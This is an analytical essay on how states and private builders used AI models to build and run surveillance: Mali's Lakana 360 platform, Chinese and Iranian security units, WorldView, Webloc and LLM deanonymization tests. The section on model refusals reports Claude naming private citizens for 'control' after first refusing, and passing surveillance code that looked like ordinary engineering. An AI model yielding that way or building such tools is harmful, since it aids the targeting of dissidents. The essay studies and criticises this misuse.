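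On a team of ten, several engineers would have noticed the change, and any of them could have objected or told a journalist. Here only the consultant and the model needed to be involved. Anthropic reports that Claude refused some requests in its Chinese and Iranian cases but mentions no refusal in this one. A request to change one component's default setting can look like ordinary software maintenance, especially if the model has access to only that part of the code.

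### What each party supplied

| Input | Supplied by | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | The state and the three operators | Whether the operators had a choice is unknown |
| Legal authority or impunity | The state | The platform bypasses the court-order rule |
| Software engineering | Claude, directed by the consultant | Claude did design and engineering work |
| Computing power | Probably the state | The platform runs on local machines |
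| Analysts | ANSE, with a local model | The model drafts the dossiers |
| Upkeep | Unclear | The consultant has lost the Claude account |
| Someone to act on the output | The security services | They have a record of detentions and abductions |

Anyone building a mass surveillance system needs data, impunity and someone to act on the results, and the state supplied all three. A hobbyist in Bamako with the same Claude account could have written much of the same software but would have had no calls to put into it.

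*Transition : Alhamdou Ag Ilyène révèle le rachat de la licence* (2026) reports the communications minister's announcement on 23 June that the government had bought back the licence of SOTELMA, the country's original telephone company. The government paid 160 billion CFA francs (about €244 million) and became the majority shareholder again. Ownership might explain the platform's access to SOTELMA's network, but not to the other two operators' networks. The announcement also came near the end of the period in which Anthropic was closing these accounts, so the platform probably got its data some other way, such as through an order to the companies.

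Anthropic notes that the US State Department and rights monitors have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society groups. An officer with a Lakana 360 dossier works for a state that already targets such people.

The consultant had a relationship with ANSE and an idea of what ANSE wanted. Somebody also had to know which registers existed, how to reach the operators' data and which legal checks were in the way. Claude may have helped to organise this knowledge, but it could not have known what ANSE's officers would accept.

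Claude supplied the design and engineering, but some press coverage suggests it also does the monitoring. *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude* (Traoré, 2026) opens by reporting that the intelligence services are allegedly using Claude to monitor the SIM cards. Anthropic's own wording is also unclear. It writes in one sentence that the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers on phone numbers, but states elsewhere that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers. Both statements can be true if Claude wrote the dossier component and a different model, running in Mali, writes the dossiers.

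### Whether the consultant could program

Anthropic uses Mali as its leading example of AI "in place of an engineering workforce". The case supports this claim about headcount, but it doesn't show that AI let an unskilled person build a national surveillance system, because Anthropic never describes the consultant's skills.

Anthropic's description of the consultant could fit an engineer who has spent 15 years building billing systems for phone companies, or a former official with good contacts who has never written a program. The engineer could have delivered Lakana 360 without Claude, given eight colleagues and enough time, so Claude would have replaced the colleagues. For the former official, Claude would have made an almost impossible project achievable, which is a much larger uplift. Anthropic also gives no cost or build time, so nobody can work out how much faster the job went, even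 if the consultant was an experienced engineer.

The evidence weakly suggests that the person was an engineer. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), a report by Agence France-Presse, calls them a "tech consultant" and says they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An intelligence service would also probably choose someone with technical experience to work with phone networks. But a consultant can advise on technology without being able to program, and Claude could have proposed much of the design.

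Anthropic says the developers in its weapons cases used Claude on hardware "with which they already had expertise", which warns readers against treating them as beginners. Its account of Mali doesn't say whether the consultant could already program. The company could probably tell from the conversations it reviewed. Correcting a badly designed database would show that the consultant could program, while pasting in one error message after another and asking what each meant would suggest otherwise. The case would be far more useful as evidence if Anthropic disclosed this.

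It is safer to say that one person using Claude did the work of a software team than that one person built the whole system. Anthropic found one subscriber but could not see people who worked on the project without Claude. Engineers at the phone companies may have connected the data, and ANSE's technicians may have set up the servers.

The case also doesn't show how often such projects succeed, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. If 20 other consultants tried something similar and gave up, their failures would be much less likely to appear in a threat report.

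### What Mali could have bought

What AI added in Mali depends on how good the government's other options for getting surveillance software were. The same report from Anthropic describes an account linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor, that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Journalists had earlier found an S2T brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military, which shows that vendors pitch surveillance systems to governments outside the richest countries. The brochure doesn't prove a sale, and profiling social media posts is a different product from intercepting calls. Since S2T apparently used Claude, surveillance products that governments buy may now be partly AI-built too.

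Interception vendors rarely publish prices, so the available figures are for other kinds of systems:

| Purchase | Price | Why it differs from Lakana 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese "smart city" systems in eleven African countries | More than $2 billion in total | Mostly cameras, plate readers and data analysis |
| Palantir's software for the Los Angeles police | About $1.8 million a year | One city, no interception of calls |

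The first figure, which averages about $180 million per country, comes from research by the African Digital Rights Network. The Human Rights Foundation summarises that research in *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 8*, which lists Algeria, Uganda, Nigeria, Rwanda and Zimbabwe among the buyers. Much of the money pays for street equipment, which no coding model can replace. The Palantir figure is closer to what the consultant built because it covers software that joins databases, but prices for an American police department may be a poor guide to what Mali would be charged.

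Neither figure shows what ANSE saved, but Mali's spending suggests that engineers' wages were not the obstacle. If Lakana 360 had needed ten engineers for two years, at €50,000 a year each, their wages would have come to €1 million, or about 0.4% of what the government said it had paid for SOTELMA's licence.

Even a government with the money to hire ten engineers may struggle to find that many in Bamako who know phone networks and are willing to work for an intelligence service. A foreign vendor may keep access to the system, refuse to change it or withdraw support under pressure from its home government. The account of the SOTELMA purchase presents it as strengthening Mali's sovereignty in telecoms, and a government with that aim might prefer a local consultant to an imported product. AI would then have made it easier to build the system locally and in secret, even if price hardly mattered.

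Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. This is plausible for Mali, where ANSE could probably have obtained some version of this platform without AI, though perhaps later or with more outsiders involved.

### Reactions since September

Nearly everything known about Lakana 360 comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool the consultant used and has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. Axios, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), and Agence France-Presse's short passage on Mali include no reply from Mali's government or its phone companies. Their silence doesn't confirm the story, since intelligence services often don't answer questions about their systems.

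Malian journalists would take a serious risk by investigating the platform. In January 2026 the government banned the magazine *Jeune Afrique* "in all its forms", according to Human Rights Watch's *Mali's Junta Cracks Down on Freedom of Expression* (2026). In June the authorities arrested two prominent journalists within two days, according to the Associated Press (2026). One of them, Abdramane Keita, had said on television that JNIM, an armed group linked to al-Qaeda, controlled the northern town of Kidal. *Broadcast suspension and arrests of journalists* reports that in 2025 three local radio stations each lost three months of airtime after they criticised soldiers' conduct or relayed criticism of the authorities. These events came before Anthropic published its findings and help to explain why nobody inside Mali had exposed the platform first.

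The government could make a serious case for intercepting its enemies' calls, since JNIM and separatist fighters seized Kidal during large coordinated attacks in April 2026. But searching everyone's calls for unknown fighters would mostly flag innocent people, as in the earlier example of 100 plotters in a million. ANSE could have asked a court for known fighters' records, so the court-order rule that the consultant bypassed would not necessarily have stopped it from pursuing them.

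### Why the ban didn't stop it

Anthropic closed the consultant's account and added detection methods to catch similar work, but the platform kept running. Anthropic can block access to Claude, which runs on computers the company controls, but not to code that users have already saved. The consultant had designed Lakana 360 to run entirely on machines in Mali, with a local language model for the dossiers, so the finished system had no connection to Anthropic.

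Axios reports that the government "ultimately" deployed the platform with other models, which could suggest that it switched after the ban, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe a switch. An intelligence service has an obvious reason to run its own model from the start, because otherwise it would be sending intercepted calls to an American company.

AfriqueITNews' *Le Mali a utilisé l'IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026) concludes that AI companies are powerless once a state has used their tools for surveillance, and describes AI as the "irrevocable" architect of the system. This is true of the code already installed, but it overstates how permanent the system is, because somebody has to keep repairing it. The platform also depends heavily on the consultant who built it. If the consultant leaves, ANSE will own a large body of code that perhaps nobody else has read.

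The ban makes those repairs harder, though probably not by much. Klein told Axios that Anthropic has seen banned or frustrated users move to open-source models. Those models should be good enough for many repairs, and a successor could also ask one to explain the consultant's code.

Banning an account does more if the company acts before the software is finished. Anthropic caught the S2T account at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages of its surveillance process against real targets. But an unfinished surveillance platform can look like any other business software. Someone importing phone records and building a customer search page might work for a phone company's billing department. The purpose becomes much clearer when the user asks for voice matching across SIM cards or removes a warrant check, but by then they may already have most of the code.

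Lakana 360 became public because the consultant used Claude, which Anthropic was checking for misuse. If the consultant had used a downloaded model from the start, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect.

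## Chinese and Iranian security units

China and Iran have much larger security services than Mali, and both were running surveillance systems before AI could write code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each caught users who seem to work for these services. Some had a model write or repair software, as the consultant in Mali did. Others gave it posts, articles or names and had it do an analyst's job of reading, translating, sorting and writing up. A model can stand in for a programmer or for staff with enough time and the right languages, and a user who has it do the analysis may not need any software at all.

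### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media. They said the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to protest about human rights in China, and passed the results to Chinese authorities. They used ChatGPT to proofread claims that findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims.

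One account in the group also used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for the tool. The code already existed, so the user could program, knew someone who could, or had a first version from another model. Most of the code specified Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that runs on a good desktop computer, for the tool's analysis. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on its models and could not tell whether anyone had deployed it.

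The users in OpenAI's October 2025 cases wanted designs and proposals, not working software. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to track the travel of "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. Comparing the two is a fairly ordinary database job. The hard part for most builders would be getting the records, which a Chinese police force may already have. A good proposal could still help an official get the budget to hire engineers.

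Other users asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who organised a petition in Mongolia. It gave them only public information, which didn't include the answers. The model may not have known them, so this doesn't necessarily show that safeguards worked.

In a later case, the users' vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send alerts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it. OpenAI's next disclosures were about propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers one campaign, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian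 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises an October report on two more.

Of these cases, only Peer Review involved code for a monitoring tool. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found more generally that the people OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working "rather than building new workflows around AI". Some of the users Anthropic caught in 2026 had gone further.

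### Two Iranian units and one set of files

Anthropic picked its cases by hand, so they can't show how common such use is among security units. The company banned 16 accounts run by two units in Iran, which it links with high confidence to paramilitary domestic security bodies. Both units fed a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman has a tab labelled "action" and lists their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

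A provincial unit in Qom used Claude for its software engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times. A member of the unit used it to harvest people's identities in bulk from large social networks. Anthropic also lists a tool that finds the person behind a phone number, one that unmasks users of a messaging app, and a fake page that tricks people into entering their national ID. All of these help with entity resolution, the problem that Ana's prepaid phone posed. Here Claude wrote code, and other officers then used the tools to profile people.

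Provincial units like this one are among the most likely to gain a new ability from AI. Anthropic says the Iranian units used Claude for "code, speed, engineering skill, and analysis", which suggests they were short of skill as well as time. But it doesn't say whether anyone in Qom could program. It also says Claude maintained some existing code, so the units already had software of their own.

The other unit has seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to keep a database of Iranians' identity records and to have profiled 6,388 people in a single year, or about 18 a day. Anthropic doesn't say whether the unit was already using Claude that year, so the figure can't be used to measure how much Claude helped.

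Claude built this unit a web interface for Arman, working from the source code of the part that stores and retrieves the files, so other engineers had already built the core of the system. According to Anthropic, the two units shared no code or staff, but both used Claude to fix the same technical and usability problems with Arman. Local offices could apparently make repairs that once would have had to wait for the central system's engineers.

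The same unit ran a social network analysis on 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would need about 431 hours, or 11 working weeks, to read them all. A security agency with seven departments could have assigned someone to that. Free software can also map which accounts reply to each other without anyone reading the tweets. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the work Claude did by reading posts and how much by writing code. It also doesn't say how many of the 39 accounts the unit already knew about. The US privacy board asked the same question about the NSA's success stories.

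Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that another Iranian group, the government-backed hackers APT42, used Google's Gemini in an attempt to develop and test a "Data Processing Agent" for searching personal data. The agent would turn questions in ordinary language, such as who owns a phone number or where someone has travelled, into database queries. It could also list people who share an attribute. The AI would thus help the agent's builder and also spare its users from having to program. Police with Palantir's Gotham could already run many such searches by filling in a form, but APT42 was trying to build its own version for data it apparently already held. Google disabled the accounts.

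### Number plates, phones and a Telegram group

A separate Iranian account used Claude to design parts of a domestic mass surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. The user also gathered information on US naval forces and developed business software for Iranian state systems, so they were probably an experienced programmer who wanted to work faster.

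Combining license plate and phone data could map people's ties without call records. A plate camera identifies a car, and an intercepted identifier shows that a particular phone was nearby. If two phones keep appearing alongside the same car, their owners probably travel together, even if they never call each other. Anthropic doesn't say whether the platform was designed for this or was ever finished. The state would also have to supply the cameras and interception equipment.

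The same user built software to analyse a private Telegram group of 244 people, including the ties among its members. A group that size has 29,646 possible pairs, far too many to check by hand but easy for a computer to process. This is a clear, small-scale example of relational surveillance with AI-written code. The user had an export of the group's messages from the same day, so somebody had access to the group, perhaps as a member or through a member's phone.

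### Chinese desks and pipelines

In most of Anthropic's Chinese cases, people used Claude for analysis. One person ran what was probably an intelligence desk for religious affairs. They gave Claude material in several languages, and it produced dossiers in Chinese that followed fixed templates. The targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each dossier had to list the target's scandals and anything else that could serve as leverage.

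Anthropic's overview describes a much bigger change, in which a unit that once had "many teams of analysts" is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios repeated this, but Anthropic's detailed account of the case says only that one operator did the work of a team, and gives neither the earlier staffing nor the monthly output. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned about the earlier teams, and the claim is weak if it came from a user's own description of the office.

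"Investigation" could also mean anything from a paragraph to a full dossier. One person reviewing 2,000 a month would have about five minutes for each, enough to fix the formatting but not to check whether two social media accounts belong to the same priest. A large saving in labour is still believable, because language models are good at translating, summarising and filling in templates. The operator needed little or no programming for this work.

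Language skills mattered most in an operation against Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. The user worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic. Software other than Claude extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese, matched people's identities across platforms and mapped their networks. It also drafted recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in.

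The Chinese state has Arabic speakers, but Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor, who may not have had access to any. AI let this person do relational surveillance that would otherwise have required a linguist. The user also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Those relatives give a recruiter leverage only if China's domestic security services are willing to act against them, so this part of the plan still depended on the state.

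A city's cyber police unit used Claude for both code and analysis. With Claude Code, it ran a pipeline that collected material through a web browser, queried a government surveillance database and sent supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. One account it followed belonged to Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, who posts protest footage and censored news from China. The police already had the database, but without Claude's help they might have needed a contractor to build an automated routine that used it alongside social media. Anthropic says the users also "attempted to develop" a monitoring dashboard, so at least part of the system may never have worked properly.

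Anthropic linked this unit to a local state security bureau that used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and campaign groups abroad. The bureau also asked Claude for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It wrote up its method as a manual, including a prompt for colleagues to reuse. Once one capable person has worked out a method, a manual lets less skilled colleagues follow it.

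Another Chinese user, probably a contractor with government clients, had Claude score news articles for political sensitivity and turn them into official briefings. The system handled 15 to about 30 foreign articles a day. One or two people with the right languages could read that many, so AI mainly saved the contractor the cost of hiring them. Google has seen Gemini used for similar research. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* reports that a known Chinese hacking group had it compile information on specific people in Pakistan and on the structure of separatist organisations in various countries.

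### A vendor's pilot

The surveillance vendor S2T was advertising a product by February 2023, so it probably had engineers before Claude could do much of their work. The account linked to S2T gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each answer.

The system sorted people into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. Claude also wrote briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government documents, and the account was building a stock of more than 255 fake social media profiles. Most of the work Anthropic describes is analysis and writing, though it calls the whole system a platform. The Iranian unit's tweets would have filled more than 6,200 batches of 25. Feeding in posts by hand might be enough for a pilot, but a finished product would need code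 to automate it.

The table lists the code and the analysis separately for the main cases, along with what the user most likely lacked. The last column is partly guesswork because the companies seldom describe users' skills.

| User | Code from AI | Analysis by AI | Likely shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer Review accounts | Edits and debugging | Reading and translating documents | Unclear |
| Qom unit | Several surveillance tools | Little reported | Engineers |
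| Seven-department Iranian unit | Web interface | Assessing tweets | Engineers' time |
| Plate and phone developer | Platform parts, Telegram analysis tools | None reported for these tools | Time |
| Religious affairs desk | None reported | Dossiers | Analysts and languages |
| Contractor targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Little reported | Records, networks, translation | Arabic |
| Chinese cyber police | Monitoring pipeline | Daily reports | Engineers and analysts |
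| S2T account | Platform, few details | Sorting posts, briefings | Analysts' time |

The Qom unit and the cyber police are the most likely to have built software they could not have built before, but even they might have been able to hire a programmer instead.

### What the models refused

Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Anthropic saw a similar pattern with another Iranian user, who was building malware to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the work looked like ordinary web development.

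Software requests are harder to judge, because surveillance code can look like ordinary business software. Arman should have been easier to recognise as surveillance than most systems, since its files record people's beliefs. Claude worked from Arman's source code, which probably named the field for beliefs, so checking the whole project might have revealed its purpose.

In the Chinese cases, Claude didn't reliably refuse open requests for profiling either. It wrote the religious affairs dossiers although the templates called for leverage over the targets. Claude refused when a police academy student asked for a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring them closely. In the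 Syrian operation, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or creating fake personas on a large scale, but it helped with the recruitment messages. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" across the Chinese police and state security cases.

These accounts don't provide enough data to calculate a refusal rate for surveillance requests. The nine-in-ten figure covers one user's malware requests, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. It also gives no count of the software requests that Claude accepted or refused, though researchers can count both in laboratory tests.

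A refusal may also have little effect on the project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

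The user's reports also described police teams using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly by running open-weight models on their own machines. According to the reports, teams in one province had tried models including the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the Peer Review code was also written for a model that its users could run themselves. In such cases, the users' editing requests may have done more to expose the work than OpenAI's refusals did to stop it.

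### Whether AI changes whom states watch

Anthropic's Jacob Klein holds that AI makes surveillance cheaper without changing whom states target. The cases support this view as it applies to groups, since Hong Kong democrats, Tibetans, Falun Gong followers and the Iranian opposition were targets long before Claude existed. Iran had also used AI against its opponents before these cases. The security company Recorded Future (2026) says the state deployed AI-driven surveillance during and after the 2022 protests, and that these systems probably helped it violently suppress unrest in January 2026.

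Klein's view is less convincing for individuals, because compiling files faster lets a state profile lower-priority people. Suppose a religious affairs office has 100 eight-hour working days for dossiers. If each takes two days, it can profile 50 people, and will probably choose bishops and well-known activists. If each takes an hour, it can profile 800. The extra 750 will come from the same religious communities, but most will be people like teachers, parishioners and relatives.

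Strandburg described how expense once protected a suspect's contacts in much the same way. The targets of the real religious affairs desk ranged from senior church leaders to private citizens, and one was an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Anthropic has no list of targets from before the desk used AI, so it can't show that the desk had begun targeting a wider range of people.

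Klein also told Axios that individual employees and contractors can now automate work that used to take teams of analysts. The religious affairs desk fits this, but the Chinese police operation that OpenAI described still had a large staff. According to one of the user's reports, it had 300 operators in a single province, working on propaganda and harassment as well as research. A security service that needs fewer analysts because of AI may give them other work instead of letting them go.

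The way companies find these cases may also make Klein's view look stronger than it is. Investigators can recognise a list of famous dissidents or a phrase like "stability maintenance". If a state began watching delivery drivers or parents at a school, its requests would be harder to spot and might look like market research. According to OpenAI, the users who wanted a system for watching "key persons" also asked ChatGPT to assess public opinion risks from school bullying, traffic enforcement and crowds in Shanghai. Chinese officials worried about these issues before AI, but the requests concern a much wider public than the dissidents in most of Anthropic's cases.

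## Private builders, bought data and profiling agents

The security units in China and Iran had police databases to search and officers to act on what they found. Private investigators, stalkers and curious programmers usually have neither. They can still use public data, buy more from brokers, and have AI agents look people up on the web.

### Three days and six years

The best-known homemade system of 2026 is WorldView, a dashboard built by Bilawal Sidhu, a former product manager at Google. It shows live aircraft, ships and satellites on a 3D globe in a web browser. Many people who saw it online said that Palantir was finished.

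Reports of how long Sidhu took to build the dashboard range from two hours to three days. Griffin (2026) gives two hours in the headline of *An ex google dev vibe coded a Palantir-like surveillance clone* and three days in the text. Sidhu called it a weekend project in a video, *Ex-Google PM Builds God's Eye to Monitor Iran in 4D* (2026), and later wrote on LinkedIn that it took three days, so three days is the best figure. YesPress' *Bilawal Sidhu*, which quotes the LinkedIn post, dates the build to April 2026, but Griffin was already describing the dashboard on 3 March.

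The post continues, "But I also spent six years at Google." Sidhu has a degree in computer science and worked on Google Maps, so he knew which public feeds existed and what a browser could draw. He gave separate technical problems to several AI agents running on Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. To stop the browser from crashing, he told the agents to make it load a city's main roads before its side streets. A beginner could have typed that instruction but would probably have taken longer to realize it was needed.

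WorldView is therefore good evidence that one experienced person can now do a small team's work on a prototype, but it is little evidence of what beginners can do. Sidhu had spent years building similar products with many engineers and was amazed to have done this one alone. He gave no estimate of how long it would have taken him by hand, so nobody can calculate his speed-up.

### What the globe shows

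The first version tracked more than 6,700 commercial flights, along with military aircraft, satellites and earthquakes. It also projected live pictures from public cameras in Austin, Texas, onto a 3D model of the city. About a week later the United States struck Iran, and Sidhu had a swarm of agents save public signals before they disappeared. He could then replay the strikes minute by minute, with ships changing course, countries closing their airspace and the internet going down in Tehran.

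Some of what looks like surveillance is simulated. The moving traffic in parts of Dubai is an animation based on a road map, and the night-vision and thermal modes are visual effects. The globe shows where real satellites were, but not the pictures they took. Sidhu noticed that satellites often passed over a site around the time of a strike, and guessed that governments were photographing their targets before and after. They may well have been, but the timing could also be a coincidence. If 30 imaging satellites each pass over a region twice a day, one passes every 24 minutes on average.

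Aircraft and ships are also much easier to track than people because they broadcast identifiers. Sidhu never had to work out whether two records referred to the same plane, whereas a police database may list one man under three spellings of his name. One of Palantir's founders responded to the excitement by pointing out that the company works with classified data on secure systems. Sidhu agreed and said he could only dream of having such data. Griffin likewise notes that records of individuals' behaviour, such as those Meta holds, remain private.

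WorldView isn't relational surveillance as defined here, because it has no records of people and so no ties between them to map. Even the term "mass surveillance" fits poorly, since the Austin cameras film the public but neither Sidhu nor Griffin mentions software that recognises the people in the pictures.

Founders of defence companies told Sidhu that his graphics were far ahead of those in the systems the US military buys. They had a reason to flatter him, since they wanted to work with him, but they may be right about the graphics. Making an attractive map is much easier than building a secure connection to an army's databases.

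Sidhu has since released a free version, with its source code, through his site, *God's Eye View*. Programmers have made 1,901 copies of the code on GitHub to keep or modify, according to OSS Insight's *bilawalsidhu/gods-eye-view*. IBTimes UK's *Free Palantir 'War Room' Alternative Created by Solo Dev* (2026) describes a similar free product, World Monitor, by the developer Elie Habib. Someone who wants a globe with aircraft on it can now download one, so a coding model adds almost nothing to what that person can do. AI has still helped them indirectly, through Sidhu's use of it.

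### Phones for sale

Private data about people's movements is also for sale. Webloc, a product of the US company Penlink, tracks phones using data that apps and advertising firms collect. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) reconstructs how it works from leaked proposals, contracts and release notes.

The data can come from tracking software inside an app, such as a game or weather app, that sends the phone's location to a broker. It can also come from the automatic auctions that decide which advert a person sees. Each auction takes less than a second and sends details of the user to dozens or hundreds of firms. Either way, a typical record contains a time, a place and an advertising ID, which is a code that identifies the phone. Penlink told Citizen Lab that its suppliers use software in apps, obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive locations. Citizen Lab could not establish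 where the data comes from today.

In a 2021 proposal to El Salvador's police, a reseller promised constantly updated records from 500 million devices worldwide. That figure is a sales claim, and it counts any device the system detected at least once a month. Customers could also look back over three years of movements, according to a 2023 document about a contract with a US law enforcement agency.

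Using Webloc takes no programming. An analyst marks an area on a map and gets a list of the phones that were there, or marks two areas and gets a list of the phones that were in both. One screenshot in the proposal shows 1,433 location records from parts of Italy and Romania, with two phones that appeared in both countries. A heat map of a phone's daytime and nighttime locations usually reveals its owner's workplace and home. The records don't include names, but US regulators have found that many businesses link advertising IDs to names, addresses and phone numbers.

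Police in Tucson, Arizona, used the system to investigate a series of thefts, including thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes, by looking for phones that had been near the crime scenes. The search led them to an apartment the phones kept returning to, a bar where the suspect worked, and a woman who turned out to be his former girlfriend.

### Ties from shared places

Finding the girlfriend was a small example of relational surveillance, and Webloc has a feature for this. Release notes from 2022 describe a tool called "Cross Analysis – Connections", which links devices, and so their owners, by the places they have both visited. A licensed customer can therefore map ties between strangers without writing any code.

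The map will have many gaps, because location records reveal a meeting only if they include both people's phones. If the data covers a random share c of the population, location records can reveal at most c² of all ties. Call records reveal a larger share, which Radaelli and colleagues give as 1 − (1 − c)², because either person's records are enough.

| Share of people covered (c) | Ties visible in call records | Ties visible in location records |
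|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 44% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |

The first row roughly matches Webloc's claimed worldwide coverage, since 500 million devices would cover about 6% of all people at one device per person. Coverage varies by region, so some cities may be closer to the second row. The share would be higher if friends use the same apps, and lower if the system records phones only a few times a month, because it would miss most of their owners' meetings.

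Location data also suggests ties that don't exist. In an apartment block with 200 residents, 19,900 pairs of people spend every night within a few metres of each other, and most of these pairs barely know each other. An analyst can ignore pairs who live or work in the same building, but will then miss colleagues who are also friends.

These faults matter much less when police are following one person. Citizen Lab notes that 90% of the data could be wrong without affecting such a search, as long as the target's phone is among the devices. Webloc is therefore probably better at finding where a suspect sleeps than at mapping friendships across a city.

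### Who can buy it

Every Webloc customer that Citizen Lab confirmed is a public body, but some are small. The confirmed customers include Hungary's domestic intelligence service, the US immigration agency ICE, a fusion centre in West Virginia and the police of Elk Grove, a city in California. Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, its tool for searching social media, so published prices cover both products and sometimes others.

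| Buyer | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | One year from September 2025 | Up to $2.3 million |
| El Salvador's national police | Contract from December 2020 | $680,000 |
| Dallas police | Three years from 2025 | $303,963 |
| Texas Department of Public Safety | One year from 2021 | $198,000 |
| Pinal County sheriff, Arizona | 2022 and 2023 | About $90,000 |

Pinal County paid less for Webloc than it would often cost to employ one programmer for a year. A sheriff's office with that much to spend has little reason to build its own tracker. It also couldn't match Webloc, because a coding model can write the search screen but can't supply the phone location data. For police who can buy Webloc, a home-made tool would usually be the worse choice.

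Some buyers hardly used Webloc. A spokesperson for the Pinal County sheriff said one analyst had used the system only a few times, and Dallas police said it was not widely used in the department. Los Angeles police ran 1,319 queries across Webloc and Tangles in 2023, or fewer than four a day.

It is less clear what private buyers can get. Cobwebs Technologies, the Israeli company that developed Webloc and merged with Penlink in 2023, also sold surveillance products to commercial clients. That year it announced that it would provide Tangles to a private American organisation that says it hunts paedophiles and tracks sex workers. Tangles can identify groups of people from their shared friends or workplaces, so the organisation may have been able to do relational surveillance without Webloc. There is no evidence that an ordinary person could get a Webloc licence.

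AI-written code would make more difference to someone who obtained raw location records from a broker, because those records come without Webloc's maps and menus. Finding phones that repeatedly appear together is an ordinary database task. Webloc's customers may benefit too, since a 2021 Vietnamese specification suggests that they can export the underlying records. A police analyst with a coding model could then run searches that Penlink didn't build into Webloc.

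Penlink disputes parts of Citizen Lab's account. It says that some of the products described no longer exist, and that Webloc now contains only locations tied to device identifiers, without the age, gender and interests that appear in the 2021 documents. Citizen Lab could not verify the claim about Webloc. Even if it is true, the tool for linking devices would need only locations.

### Unmasking people from their posts

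AI agents can also profile people from what those people and others put online. The user needs to write little or no code, because the agent does the searching and reading.

Pseudonyms have protected people online mainly because unmasking someone took hours of skilled work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent could do it. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They condensed each user's posts into a description, removed anything that directly identified the person, and had the agent search the web for a match. It correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

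The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy test. Someone who links a forum account to their CV isn't trying to hide, and has probably left clues that a cautious person would have avoided. The agent was less successful on two smaller sets of Reddit users, finding between 25% and 52% of them.

A trial with people whose identities had actually been hidden is more informative. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 in which the scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't confirm them with certainty. In the other 22 cases, the agent refused or gave no answer. The researchers don't report refusals separately, so the figures don't show how much the model's safeguards protected people. Scientists are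 also unusually easy to identify because they publish papers about the work they describe.

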